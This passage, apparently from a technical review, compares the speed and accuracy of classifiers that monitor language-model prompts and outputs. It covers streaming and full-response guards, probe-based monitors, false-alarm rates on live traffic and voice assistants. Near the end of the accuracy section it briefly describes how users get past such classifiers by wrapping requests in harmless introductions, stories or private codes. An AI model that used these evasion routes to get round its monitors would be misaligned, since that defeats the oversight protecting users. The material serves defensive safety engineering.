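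The slowest guard took 9.5 milliseconds per decision, barely less than the 9.8 milliseconds the smaller Llama model took to produce each token. After a 100-millisecond stall, the guard would make up only 0.3 milliseconds per token, so it would need about 330 tokens, or more than 3 seconds, to catch up. The fastest guard, at 2.4 milliseconds per decision, would need about 14 tokens. A guard could recover sooner by reading all the waiting tokens in one pass. Kavumba and colleagues report only averages, so their results don't show how often stalls happen.

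One way to estimate how many extra tokens a slow guard would let through is to divide the guard's time per token by the model's, round up, and subtract 1. If the guard takes 25 milliseconds per token and the model takes 20, the ratio is 1.25 and the estimate is one extra token. This is too optimistic if the guard checks every token in turn, because it falls another 5 milliseconds behind with each one. By token 300 it would be 1.5 seconds, or 75 tokens, behind. To keep up, a guard with a ratio above 1 has to read tokens in groups or skip some verdicts. None of the measured pairings has this problem.

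### A guard with a 100-millisecond limit

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that Uber uses with its customer-facing AI agents. It blocks attacks and can block requests outside an agent's job, such as asking a ride-booking assistant for medical advice. It checks each request before the agent starts work and each response before the user sees it. The product waits for both checks, so Uber wanted 90% of calls to the guard to finish within 100 milliseconds.

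Uber first tested five models on its own hardware. The fastest, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, had a median delay of 81 milliseconds but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, depending on the test set. Qwen3-30B-A3B approved 99% to 100%, with a median delay of 95 milliseconds. It was faster than an 8-billion-parameter model, which took 170 milliseconds, because it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. But it wrongly approved 15% of the attacks, compared with 7% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Uber chose it anyway because the smaller models would have blocked too many customers.

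In later tests of the production system, the same model's median was only 19 to 25 milliseconds. Pal and colleagues explain how they kept the calls short:

- The guard writes a single token, for "allow" or "block", so nearly all its time goes into reading.
- About 93% of its input consists of instructions and policy text that stay the same between requests. The system caches its results for this part and processes only the new text.
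- The system rejects prompts longer than 4,096 tokens before they reach the GPU. These make up 2.1% of production traffic.

The new serving system cut the time per call by an estimated 30% or so compared with the earlier one. The rest of the drop from 95 milliseconds must have come from other differences between the tests, perhaps in caching or prompt length. A developer who knows only which model a guard uses can't predict its delay to within a factor of four.

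The slowest calls were more sensitive to load. As load rose from 5 to 50 requests per second, 90th percentile latency stayed between 57 and 61 milliseconds, but the 99th percentile rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds, passing 100 at 30 requests per second. The rejection rule helps keep these figures low, and a product that had to check very long prompts would have more slow calls.

The two checks in a typical exchange add 40 to 50 milliseconds in total, plus network and application time, which the measurements exclude. Adding the two checks' 90th percentiles doesn't give the 90th percentile of the total, because both checks are rarely slow in the same exchange. If their times are independent, at least one check is slower than its 90th percentile in 19% of exchanges, and both are in 1%.

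Caching also makes a long policy practical. Pal and colleagues compared a guard that had only a general description of each agent with one that had a list of permitted requests and responses. After one round of revisions to the list, the share of unwanted messages that the guard approved fell from 25.0% to 4.7%, while false positives stayed just under 4%. The list is part of the cached text shared across requests, so it adds little time to each one. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the test messages were mostly synthetic and the researchers labelled them using the same kind of list that they gave the guard.

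### What PGuard adds to the generating model

Lin and colleagues measured how much PGuard, the Alibaba probe system described earlier, slows the model it monitors. They ran three Qwen3.5 models, with 9, 35 and 122 billion parameters, with and without PGuard on the same machines. They alternated between the two setups over four rounds, which reduces the effect of any gradual change in a machine's speed. Each test used 256 requests, eight at a time. The table gives the worst result for each variant across the three models and three prompt lengths.

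| Variant | Added time to first token | Added time per output token | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless | 1.54% | 1.78% | 1.73% |
| Moving average | 3.56% | 2.40% | 2.26% |
| Recurrent | 1.38% | 3.07% | 2.89% |

The moving-average variant delayed the first token most because it has to calculate running averages over the whole prompt. The recurrent variant summarises the prompt in one parallel step, but it slowed generation of the answer most because it must update its memory for every token.

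Lin and colleagues report percentages instead of milliseconds. If the first token normally took 450 milliseconds, the limit in MLPerf's interactive chat test, an increase of 3.56% would add 16 milliseconds. At 20 milliseconds per token, an increase of 3.07% would add 0.6 milliseconds per token. A 300-token answer that normally takes 6 seconds would then take 0.18 seconds longer, and few users would notice this or the delay to the first token.

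The measurements aren't precise enough to rank the variants. In one test, the 35-billion-parameter model appeared to generate text 0.93% faster with the stateless variant. Extra computation can't speed a model up, so errors of around 1 percentage point seem likely. The recurrent variant's throughput losses with 4,096-token prompts also differ between two sets of results. For the three models, they were 1.5%, 2.0% and 1.7% in one set and 0.9%, 1.1% and 0.9% in the other. The evidence supports an overhead of a few percent at this load, but it can't distinguish 1% from 2%.

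The comparison also leaves out part of the effect of the moving-average variant's memory use. This variant needs up to 2.7 gibibytes of working space per GPU, so Lin and colleagues reserved only 80% of GPU memory for the generating model and its cache, compared with 90% for the stateless variant. They also reserved 80% when they ran the model without PGuard. The smaller share probably made no difference with eight requests at a time, but a busy server with less cache can handle fewer conversations at once.

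### Where the overhead comes from

PGuard does very little arithmetic compared with the generating model. Most of the delay it could add comes from interrupting the GPU's work. A GPU runs small programs, called kernels, from a queue that the CPU fills, and it works efficiently only while that queue has something in it.

If the CPU stops to read a risk score before submitting the next kernels, the GPU can run out of work, which delays every conversation in the batch. Lin and colleagues instead copy the scores in the background and read them when the serving engine would have paused anyway. This cut the recurrent variant's throughput loss from 2.9–4.1% to 1.2–1.8%. It made the stateless variant slightly slower on all three models, though the differences were within the likely error.

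Each kernel also takes a fixed amount of time to start. PGuard has nine classifiers, one for each broad area of risk, and originally ran them with 18 small matrix multiplications. Lin and colleagues combined these into two larger ones. If each multiplication takes 5 microseconds to start, the total startup time falls from 90 microseconds to 10, or from 0.45% to 0.05% of a 20-millisecond token. The measured saving for the stateless variant was larger, at 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points of throughput.

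PGuard also computed scores that the application never read. The serving engine records the GPU's steps for one token and replays them for each new token. Because the recording included PGuard's scoring, scoring ran at every token even if the application read only one score in ten. Lin and colleagues split the recording in two, so that the memory still updates at every token but scoring runs only when needed. This reduced the overhead by 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the variant and model.

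Scoring less often delays detection, by up to nine tokens if PGuard scores every tenth token. PGuard detected most harmful answers early when it scored every token, so an operator can't assume it will detect them as early at the setting with the lowest overhead.

The last major cost was the prompt. The generating model reads a prompt in parallel, but a simple moving average has to process it one token at a time. Lin and colleagues avoid this by writing the average at token t directly in terms of an earlier one at token s:

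m<sub>t</sub> = (1 − α)<sup>t−s</sup> · m<sub>s</sub> + Σ<sub>j=s+1…t</sub> α(1 − α)<sup>t−j</sup> · h<sub>j</sub>.

Here h<sub>j</sub> is the list of activations at token j and α is the weight of the newest token. With α = 0.5, the average after three tokens is 0.125m<sub>0</sub> + 0.125h<sub>1</sub> + 0.25h<sub>2</sub> + 0.5h<sub>3</sub>. All the weights are known in advance, so the GPU can calculate the averages for a whole chunk of the prompt with one matrix multiplication. It then carries the final average over to the next chunk. When several GPUs share a model, each one also scores a different part of the prompt, and they exchange only their highest scores.

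Together, the changes removed more than half of the lost throughput in nearly every case:

| Variant | Throughput loss before | Throughput loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless | 2.4–3.7% | 0.2–1.2% |
| Moving average | 4.6–5.3% | 1.5–2.0% |
| Recurrent | 3.3–4.9% | 0.9–1.1% |

The totals are more reliable than the improvements from individual changes. For the moving-average variant on the 35-billion-parameter model, the throughput loss fell to 0.8% partway through the changes, rose to 3.6% and ended at 2.0%. Some of that variation is probably measurement error, and some changes may work well only in combination. Even before these changes, PGuard reduced throughput by at most about 5%, so a developer with spare capacity could start with a simple version.

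### What a second model costs

Lin and colleagues also compared PGuard with separate guard models on a GPU running at full capacity. Adding a large guard model raised the compute needed per answer to as much as 2.7 times what the generating model needs alone. At 2.7 times, a GPU that could produce 100 answers a minute would produce about 37. The recurrent variant of PGuard raised compute by 3.6%, and earlier systems that read the generating model's internal state raised it by 4% to 18%.

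The 2.7 figure measures capacity, so it doesn't mean that each answer takes 2.7 times as long. An operator who gives the guard its own GPU can avoid slowing the generating model, but has to pay for that GPU. The result is compatible with StreamGuard's, in which even an 8-billion-parameter guard kept pace with the generating model, because a large separate guard can be fast enough for live use and still be expensive.

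PGuard's 3.6% is also higher than any throughput loss the recurrent variant had when handling eight requests at a time. Its overhead may therefore grow as the server gets busier, so operators should test it at the load they expect in production.

### Network time

All the measurements above exclude network time. Pal and colleagues also tried models hosted by outside companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that network and serving time kept these models from consistently meeting the 100-millisecond limit. These were general-purpose models, so a hosted service built only for moderation might be faster. Kumar and colleagues compared guardrails that included hosted filters from Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, but the researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the competing products. Network time also depends on where the product's servers are, so a developer should measure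 any hosted service from those servers, at both busy and quiet times.

### A worked example

Suppose a generating model produces its first token after 400 milliseconds and then one every 20 milliseconds, for a total of 300. A prompt check takes 25 milliseconds, or 60 in a slow case, which is close to Uber's figures. A streaming guard takes 6 milliseconds per token, like the 3-billion-parameter StreamGuard. The prompt check and the streaming guard run on their own hardware, so they don't slow the generating model.

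| Arrangement | First token shown | Last token shown |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 400 ms | 6,380 ms |
| Prompt check first, answer check in parallel | 425 ms | 6,405 ms |
| The same, with a slow prompt check | 460 ms | 6,440 ms |
| Prompt check first, each token held until its verdict | 431 ms | 6,411 ms |
| Prompt check first, generating model waits for every verdict | 431 ms | 8,205 ms |
| Both checks in parallel with the generating model | 400 ms | 6,380 ms |
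| Prompt check first, then a 25 ms full-response check | 6,430 ms | 6,430 ms |

The streaming guard spends 1.8 seconds in total checking the answer, but holding each token until the guard has checked it makes the answer finish only 6 milliseconds later, because the guard checks one token while the generating model writes the next. The user sees the full 1.8-second delay only if the generating model stops and waits for the guard after every token.

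If both guards run in another data centre and each round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the prompt check takes 75 milliseconds and the verdict on each token arrives after 56. If the product shows tokens immediately, two more will appear before it can act on a flag. If it holds each token until its verdict arrives, the first one appears after 531 milliseconds instead of 431. The lag stays the same throughout the answer because the guard can process new tokens while earlier verdicts are in transit. None of these times include the wait for extra text that a guard may need before it can recognise harm.

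## How much accuracy do fast classifiers give up?

A fast classifier can lose accuracy in three ways. If it is smaller or simpler than the classifier it replaces, it may make more mistakes on the same text. If it classifies an answer that is still being generated, it has to do so without the rest of the text. And it may flag harmful text only after the user has read it, when a correct verdict is of little use.

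F1 counts a harmful answer the same whether the classifier flags it at the first token or the last. Lenin and colleagues point out that a streaming classifier can also stop an answer because of its opening, even though the rest would have been harmless. F1 counts this as an ordinary false positive, so it doesn't show how many false positives come from judging too early.

### Two versions of the same guard

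The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* has the closest comparison, because its two kinds of guard use Qwen3 models of the same sizes and follow the same safety policy. Qwen3Guard-Gen reads the complete text, while Qwen3Guard-Stream gives a verdict at every token of an answer. Each cell shows the average F1 of Qwen3Guard-Gen, then that of Qwen3Guard-Stream.

| Test sets | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
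|---|---|---|---|
| English answers | 82.0 / 79.2 | 83.7 / 81.8 | 83.9 / 81.1 |
| Chinese answers | 84.9 / 81.9 | 87.3 / 84.9 | 87.1 / 85.0 |
| Multilingual answers | 74.2 / 70.6 | 78.1 / 75.5 | 77.6 / 75.8 |
| English prompts | 88.1 / 86.3 | 89.3 / 89.1 | 90.0 / 88.3 |
| Chinese prompts | 80.8 / 80.5 | 84.6 / 84.1 | 85.1 / 84.4 |
| Multilingual prompts | 74.8 / 64.4 | 81.6 / 80.2 | 85.0 / 82.7 |

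On English answers, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard scores 1.9 to 2.8 points lower than Qwen3Guard-Gen, which waits for the complete answer. Shrinking Qwen3Guard-Gen from 8 billion parameters to 0.6 billion lowers its score by 1.9 points on the same tests, so switching to streaming lowers the score about as much as using a model a thirteenth of the size. The 4-billion-parameter streaming model scores almost the same as the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen.

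These averages again use the better mode on each test. With strict mode on every test, the gaps on English answers would be 2.4, 2.0 and 2.7 points, so the choice of mode barely affects the comparison.

Zhao and colleagues say the streaming version loses accuracy because it has a different design and sees only part of the answer when judging it. Both versions read the whole prompt before judging it, yet Qwen3Guard-Stream scores lower on prompts in all nine comparisons, so its design must account for some of the loss.

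The largest drop on prompts, for the smallest model on multilingual text, comes mostly from 30 languages that Zhao and colleagues group together. Average F1 in those languages falls from 72.2 to 61.5, while in English the streaming version scores slightly higher. Without this outlier, the average drop is 1.1 points on prompts and 2.6 on answers. A little under half of the loss on answers comes from the design, and the rest comes from classifying the answer before it is complete and doing so hundreds of times. This is a rough estimate because the design could lower accuracy by a different amount on answers than on prompts.

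### The gap varies between tests

Another Alibaba team retested both 8-billion-parameter versions for *PGuard*, using strict mode and eight sets of answers. The average gap was similar, but the results varied much more between sets.

| Test set | F1, complete answer | F1, streaming | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Eval | 78.5 | 63.3 | −15.2 |
| Qwen3Guard's own test set | 92.4 | 80.3 | −12.1 |
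| Aegis 2.0 | 86.3 | 82.7 | −3.6 |
| WildGuardMix | 78.1 | 74.6 | −3.5 |
| BeaverTails | 86.5 | 85.1 | −1.4 |
| FineHarm | 97.2 | 96.0 | −1.2 |
| SafeRLHF | 90.9 | 93.0 | +2.1 |
| XSTest | 82.7 | 89.0 | +6.3 |
| Average | 86.6 | 83.0 | −3.6 |

S-Eval and Qwen3Guard's own test set account for nearly all of the average gap. On the other six sets, both versions average about 87. A developer who tested on only two or three of the eight sets could conclude that streaming lowers the average score by 15 points, or that it improves accuracy.

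The results may vary partly because the streaming version flags fewer answers overall. Lin and colleagues found that it flagged an average of 1.0% of answers on two collections of ordinary traffic, compared with 2.2% for the full-response version. On two tests for wrongful blocking, it flagged 0.5%, compared with 1.6%. Flagging less helps on XSTest, which has many harmless requests that sound dangerous.

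The prompt results fit the same explanation. The streaming version scored higher on general prompts (83.4 versus 81.4), mainly because of two test sets with lenient labels. It scored much lower on prompts about cyberattacks and weapons (63.1 versus 73.8).

Part of the measured loss may come from the streaming version's threshold for flagging an answer. If so, an operator could recover some recall by lowering it. To find out how much, someone would have to set both versions to flag the same share of harmless answers and then compare their recall. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues made that comparison.

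*FreoStream* (2026) argues that guards without access to future tokens refuse too much sensitive but harmless content and are weaker against jailbreaks. Qwen3Guard-Stream's low flag rates suggest that over-refusal isn't inevitable. When the rest of an answer is uncertain, a guard can flag less, but it then misses harmful content.

### Other streaming guards

StreamGuard, which forecasts where an answer is heading, comes closer to the accuracy of a full-response check than Qwen3Guard-Stream does. On six sets of English answers, Kavumba and colleagues report an average F1 of 81.9 for its 8-billion-parameter version, compared with 83.6 for Qwen3Guard-Gen, which checks full responses, and 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, both in strict mode. But StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Gen also differ in base model and training data. StreamGuard was trained on Qwen3Guard's verdicts on sampled continuations, so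 part of the 1.7-point gap is the usual one between a student model and its teacher.

HaloGuard 2.0 closes the gap on the same six test sets. Lenin and colleagues report an F1 of 83.6 for a streaming guard with 0.8 billion parameters. They chose its stopping rule using these test sets, but it still scored 83.3 on the halves they held out. A multilingual version scored 83.1 on answers in 17 languages, compared with 78.1 for the best full-response guard they tested. However, the multilingual version's training data came from the same project as the test.

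Good training data can therefore make up for not seeing the whole answer, at least on these tests. A full-response guard trained on HaloGuard's data might score higher, so the results don't rule out that streaming lowers accuracy.

Li and colleagues compared SCM, their word-level streaming classifier, with full-response classifiers trained from the same base models on the same dataset, FineHarm. F1 here is the average for harmful and harmless answers.

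| Base model | Full-response classifier | SCM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 95.7 | 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 92.8 | 97.5 |

At the two smaller sizes, SCM scores almost as high as the full-response classifier. At the largest size it scores higher, probably because of a problem in training the full-response classifier, which scored lower at that size than at either of the smaller ones.

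SCM's near-perfect scores on FineHarm are weak evidence of its accuracy elsewhere, because the test answers came from the same dataset as the training answers. When Lin and colleagues retested the largest SCM, it scored 97.3 on harmful answers in FineHarm but averaged 78.2 across all eight of their test sets, with 59.0 on XSTest. It also flagged 9.1% of answers in WildChat, while Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 1.9%.

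### What a smaller or simpler classifier loses

Like full-response guards, streaming guards lose only a little accuracy in English when they get smaller. Going from 8 billion parameters to 1 billion lowers StreamGuard's F1 on answers from 81.9 to 80.2 and raises its false-positive rate on XSTest from 4.5% to 6.3%.

Replacing a guard model with a probe loses more accuracy. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) compared a separate guard, a probe and their own design, ToRA, all monitoring a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. All three classified the same unfinished answers, so the differences between them don't come from having only part of each answer.

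ToRA adapts part of the generating model to act as a guard. For each new token, the generating model runs its lower layers once. From about the halfway point, the computation splits in two. One path continues as normal and produces the next token, and the other passes through slightly altered layers to a small classifier. Where the normal path multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, the altered path in the feed-forward blocks computes

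y = Wx + s · B(Ax).

A and B are small trained matrices, and s is a constant that scales their effect. The altered path reads the generating model's stored results for earlier tokens instead of keeping its own. The two paths also share each weight the chip fetches from memory. With only one user, the chip spends most of its time fetching weights, so the extra arithmetic adds little time.

Zibakhsh and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged at most 5%, and then at most 1%, of 1,703 harmless answers. They then ran the classifiers on the 813 harmful answers from Qwen's timing test. The delay in the table is the median number of tokens between the start of the harm and the flag.

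| Classifier | Extra time per token | Harm caught, 5% limit | Delay, 5% limit | Harm caught, 1% limit | Delay, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6 billion | 85.9% | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 61.0% | 17 tokens |
| ToRA | 3.5% | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 59.5% | 8 tokens |
| SingProbe | 1.6% | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 48.5% | 12 tokens |

SingProbe's recall on harmful content was about 13 percentage points lower than the separate guard's at either false-positive limit. Their average F1 scores on eight sets of answers were only 2.8 points apart, at 77.6 and 80.4. Two classifiers with similar F1 scores can therefore differ widely in recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

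ToRA recovered most of the accuracy the probe lost. The generating model's activations evidently contain much of the necessary information, but a classifier uses it better if it can adapt some of the layers, as Cunningham and colleagues also found when they retrained a single layer. Zibakhsh and colleagues used Qwen3Guard-Stream, the guard ToRA nearly matched, to mark where harm began in ToRA's training answers. The 3.5% overhead applies to a model serving one person on a local machine, and a busy server has less idle capacity for the second path.

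Tightening the limit from 5% to 1% lowered every classifier's recall by more than 23 percentage points, which exceeds the difference between the best and worst classifiers. It also delayed flags, since a classifier with a higher threshold needs more evidence. At 20 milliseconds per token, the separate guard's median delay rose from 0.14 to 0.34 seconds.

### How late are the flags?

Most published timing results are encouraging. SCM stopped about half of the harmful answers in FineHarm within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%. Of the harmful answers that PGuard caught, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth and 92.3% within the first fifth.

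The percentage of an answer generated before the classifier flags it doesn't measure how much harm the user saw. Suppose an answer turns harmful at token 20 and the classifier flags it at token 40. The user sees about 20 harmful tokens whether the answer is 100 or 400 tokens long, but the flag comes 40% of the way through the shorter answer and 10% of the way through the longer one, so test sets with long answers make a classifier look faster.

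PGuard's figure also excludes the harmful answers that PGuard missed. If PGuard had caught 85% of all harmful answers, for example, it would have flagged only about 73% of all harmful answers within the first tenth of their text.

Qwen's timing test is more direct, because people marked the first harmful sentence in each of its 813 answers. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard-Stream's first flag fell in that sentence in about 86.0% of cases. On the looser measure that Kavumba and colleagues used, a flag also counts as on time if it came before the harm:

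| Guard, 8 billion parameters | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict mode | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

In this test, classifiers miss harmful content more often than they flag it late. When they do flag it, it is usually by the end of the first harmful sentence.

However, the test is a weak check on harm that begins after the first sentence, because only about 73 of the 813 answers (9%) have a harmless first sentence. StreamGuard missed about 60 of the 813 or flagged them late. Kavumba and colleagues don't break the results down by where the harm begins, so those 60 could include most of the 73 answers that turn harmful partway through, or almost none of them.

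A classifier can get a good timing score by judging the prompt rather than the answer, as an early version of HaloGuard 2.0 tended to do. The score is convincing only if the same classifier allows safe answers to harmful prompts.

Detection comes later when the model writes out its reasoning. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard-Stream on 569 samples that contained both reasoning and a final answer, and it detected the harm within the first 128 tokens in about 66.8% of them. In the remaining third, the flag came later or not at all. At 20 milliseconds per token, 128 tokens take 2.6 seconds. Some of this delay is acceptable if the product hides the reasoning and the guard flags the sample before the visible answer starts.

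### Full-response guards on unfinished answers

Yu and colleagues tested how well guards built for complete answers perform on unfinished ones. They revealed each answer one short sentence at a time, about 10 tokens, and ran every guard after each sentence. A harmless answer counted as a false positive if the guard flagged it at any point.

The table covers StreamSafe (the paper's own test set) and the average of five test sets, including StreamSafe. The answers in StreamSafe include the model's written reasoning. "Caught" means the guard flagged a harmful answer by the end of the second sentence.

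| Guard | Caught, StreamSafe | Harmless answers flagged, StreamSafe | Caught, average | Harmless answers flagged, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 89.8% | 4.8% | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion | 36.9% | 12.6% | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8 billion | 52.0% | 45.4% | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 61.5% | 45.2% | 80.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 74.8% | 59.4% | 73.7% | 22.9% |
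| GPT-5.5, asked to classify | 31.1% | 7.4% | 66.3% | 17.8% |

Three of the full-response guards flagged between 45% and 59% of StreamSafe's harmless answers when they checked every prefix. They classify complete answers well. On those, Qwen3Guard-Gen had an F1 of 95.3 and WildGuard 95.4. The set has 683 harmless answers and 517 harmful or uncertain ones, so neither guard can have wrongly flagged more than about 7.5% of the harmless ones when given the complete answers. Checking every prefix increased their false positives at least sixfold.

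StreamSafe is an extreme case, probably because a model often restates a harmful request in its reasoning before refusing. On the other four sets, Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged between 5% and 20% of harmless answers. The streaming version flagged fewer harmless answers than Qwen3Guard-Gen on all five sets but was slower to catch harm.

Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard on other answers from the StreamSafe collection, which gives it an advantage there, so its results on WildGuardTest are more informative. On WildGuardTest, it caught 88.7% of harmful answers by the second sentence and flagged 4.5% of harmless ones, while Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 52.8% and flagged 4.0%. On complete answers, SentGuard's average F1 was 88.7, compared with 88.5 for Qwen3Guard-Gen, so learning to judge prefixes doesn't seem to have reduced its accuracy.

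When Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard only on complete answers, it caught 61.3% of WildGuardTest's harmful answers by the second sentence. They don't report false positives for that version, so some of the improvement from adding answer prefixes to the training data could come from flagging more answers overall, including harmless ones.

Although GPT-5.5 is a more capable, general-purpose model, it judged partial answers no better than the specialised guards when given only instructions. On average it was slower to catch harm than any other guard in the table, and it flagged more harmless answers than either SentGuard or Qwen3Guard-Stream.

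### From test rates to live traffic

When harmful answers are rare, most flags can be wrong even at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 100 of 100,000 answers are harmful, a classifier with that rate and 90% recall flags 90 harmful answers and 999 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 12 is correct. The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct at the same recall.

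Even 90% recall is optimistic at a 1% false-positive rate. Zibakhsh and colleagues measured 61% recall at that limit for the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream, which would therefore flag 61 harmful answers and the same 999 harmless ones. Raising the limit to 5% would catch about 24 more harmful answers but add roughly 4,000 false alarms.

False alarms accumulate over a conversation, as escalations do in a cascade. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, a conversation with 20 harmless answers has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping that chance below 1% requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per answer, which is the share of queries that Anthropic's production cascade flagged.

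The actual rate depends heavily on the traffic. Lin and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 0.12% of answers to the simple instructions in the Alpaca dataset but 1.94% of those in WildChat. At these rates, the chance of at least one flag in 20 answers is 2% for Alpaca and 32% for WildChat. WildChat records real conversations, so some of its flags may be correct. Flags tend to cluster, so some users would see far more than these averages suggest.

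Harmless answers in safety tests are usually harder to classify than ordinary ones, because researchers choose many of them for their resemblance to harmful answers. A rate measured on them will probably overstate false alarms in a general chat product. A developer can reliably find the product's rate only by running the classifier on its own traffic without acting on the results, which takes a lot of data. At a rate of 0.05%, the 1,703 harmless answers that Zibakhsh and colleagues used would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. A developer would need about 20,000 harmless answers to expect ten.

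How the product handles flagged answers matters as much as the false-positive rate. Cutting off 999 harmless answers out of 100,000 would annoy many users. If the product sends flagged answers to a second check, that check would process only about 1% of all answers, and most affected users would notice at most a short pause.

### Uncertain labels and fixed tests

The differences between streaming and full-response guards are often smaller than the disagreements over what counts as harmful. Switching the largest Qwen3Guard-Gen from strict mode to loose changes only how it classifies borderline cases, yet this lowers its F1 on the Aegis prompts from 91.4 to 76.0 and raises it on OpenAI's moderation prompts from 68.8 to 81.3. The labels for responses are more consistent. On six of the seven English response sets, the same switch moves F1 by less than 2 points, and on the seventh, SafeRLHF, it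 lowers F1 by 6.

Wrong labels also limit the scores. If 5% of the labels in each class of a balanced test set are wrong, a perfect classifier scores only 95. Comparing two guards on the same labels reduces this problem, but a gap of 1 or 2 points on a single test set could still come from mislabelled answers. A guard can also have an unfair advantage when the same models labelled both its training data and the test set.

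Comparisons within one paper are much more reliable than comparisons between papers. Like the streaming version, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen scored very differently on SafeRLHF in the two evaluations: 70.5 in Qwen's and 90.9 in Lin and colleagues' retest. That difference is several times larger than the average gap between the two versions on answers in either evaluation.

Timing tests also have a selection problem. Zhao and colleagues discarded samples whose annotators disagreed about where the harm began, which probably removed many of the answers that a streaming classifier would find hardest.

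Average scores can also hide failures on short answers. Debouncing requires at least two unsafe verdicts in a row, so it can never stop a one-token answer, and requiring more than two would let slightly longer answers through. Lenin and colleagues note that such rules still score well because very short harmful answers are rare in most test sets. HaloGuard 2.0 therefore stops an answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or if two in a row each score at least 0.70.

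Nearly all of these tests replay saved answers, so they can't measure how people adapt to a classifier. A user who finds that a product stops direct answers can ask for the same content after a long harmless introduction, as a story or in a private code, and keep trying until something works. Red-teamers got past Anthropic's classifiers in similar ways. A classifier will probably catch less from someone that persistent than its recall on a fixed test suggests.

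## What changes when the output is speech?

Voice assistants produce speech in two main ways. A chained system uses one model to transcribe the user's speech, a language model to write the answer, and a speech synthesiser to read it aloud. Engineers also call this design cascaded, but it is unrelated to two-stage safety checks. A direct-audio system uses a single model that takes in and produces sound, usually with a transcript alongside.

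Chaining models adds delay at every step and discards the user's tone and pacing, according to *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026), which describes OpenAI's voice product. Earlier systems that processed audio directly still relied on a separate detector to determine when the user had finished speaking. GPT-Live, which OpenAI introduced in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it processes incoming sound while it speaks and can pause or interrupt at any moment.

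The design determines where a classifier can go:

| What the classifier reads | Chained system | Direct-audio system |
|---|---|---|
| The user's words | Transcript, before the language model reads it | Separate transcript, sometimes after the answer has begun |
| The user's voice | Recording, during transcription | Recording, while the model processes it |
| The answer's words | Text, before synthesis | Transcript, with the sound or after it |
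| The answer's sound | Synthesised audio, before playback | Model's audio, if the product holds it back |

Some designs fall in between. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* describes Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, which has a "thinker" that writes text and a "talker" that produces speech, trained as one system. An operator could check the thinker's text much as in a chained system.

Checks are easiest to add to a chained system. OpenAI's *Voice agents* guide recommends this design for work that needs approvals, because the developer can run policy checks on the transcript and generate speech only from an approved answer.

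### Speaking takes longer than writing

At 150 words a minute, a 20-token sentence of about 15 words takes 6 seconds to say. At 20 milliseconds per token, the language model writes it in 0.4 seconds, so a chained system produces text 15 times as fast as it speaks.

Suppose the first token arrives after 400 milliseconds, each sentence check takes 36 milliseconds (SentGuard's average), and the synthesiser needs 150 milliseconds to start. The product voices only sentences that have passed the check. For a 300-token answer, the times in seconds are:

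| Sentence | Written | Checked | Starts playing | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.97 | None |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.22 | 6.97 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 1.62 | 12.97 | 11.2 |
| 15 | 6.38 | 6.42 | 84.97 | 78.4 |

The user waits only for the first sentence. Checking it adds 36 milliseconds, and holding it until it is complete adds another 380, unless the synthesiser needs the whole sentence anyway. Including 150 to 300 milliseconds for end-of-speech detection and transcription, the total wait is 1.1 to 1.3 seconds.

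A short opening phrase would reduce that wait. If the answer began with a five-token phrase, the product could check and voice it 0.3 seconds sooner, then check the next sentence while the phrase plays. Developers can already switch on phrases such as "let me check that" for GPT-Realtime-2, a direct-audio model, according to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026). These phrases are meant to show the user that the model is working, but in a chained system they could also give a safety check time to run.

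From the second sentence on, the product has time for a slower and more accurate check. A reasoning model that took 2 seconds per sentence would cause no silence. A full-response check also becomes useful again, because the language model finishes the 300-token answer after 6.4 seconds, while the synthesiser is still reading the first of 15 sentences. The product could check the first sentence on its own and the rest as part of the complete answer, which avoids most of the accuracy lost by judging partial text.

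The first sentence still needs a good check of its own because most of the harmful answers in Qwen's timing test turned harmful there. Many spoken replies are also only a sentence or two long, which leaves little or no spare time for checking.

A slower language model reduces the slack but doesn't remove it. At 99 milliseconds per token, the speed of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a 20-token sentence takes 2 seconds to generate, a third of the time it takes to speak. The wait for the first sentence becomes the bigger problem.

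The product must also be able to discard audio it has already generated. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* points out that a server can finish generating while the user's audio player still has a second of speech queued. If a classifier flags the answer at that point, stopping the model won't stop the queued speech from playing.

### When sound and transcript arrive together

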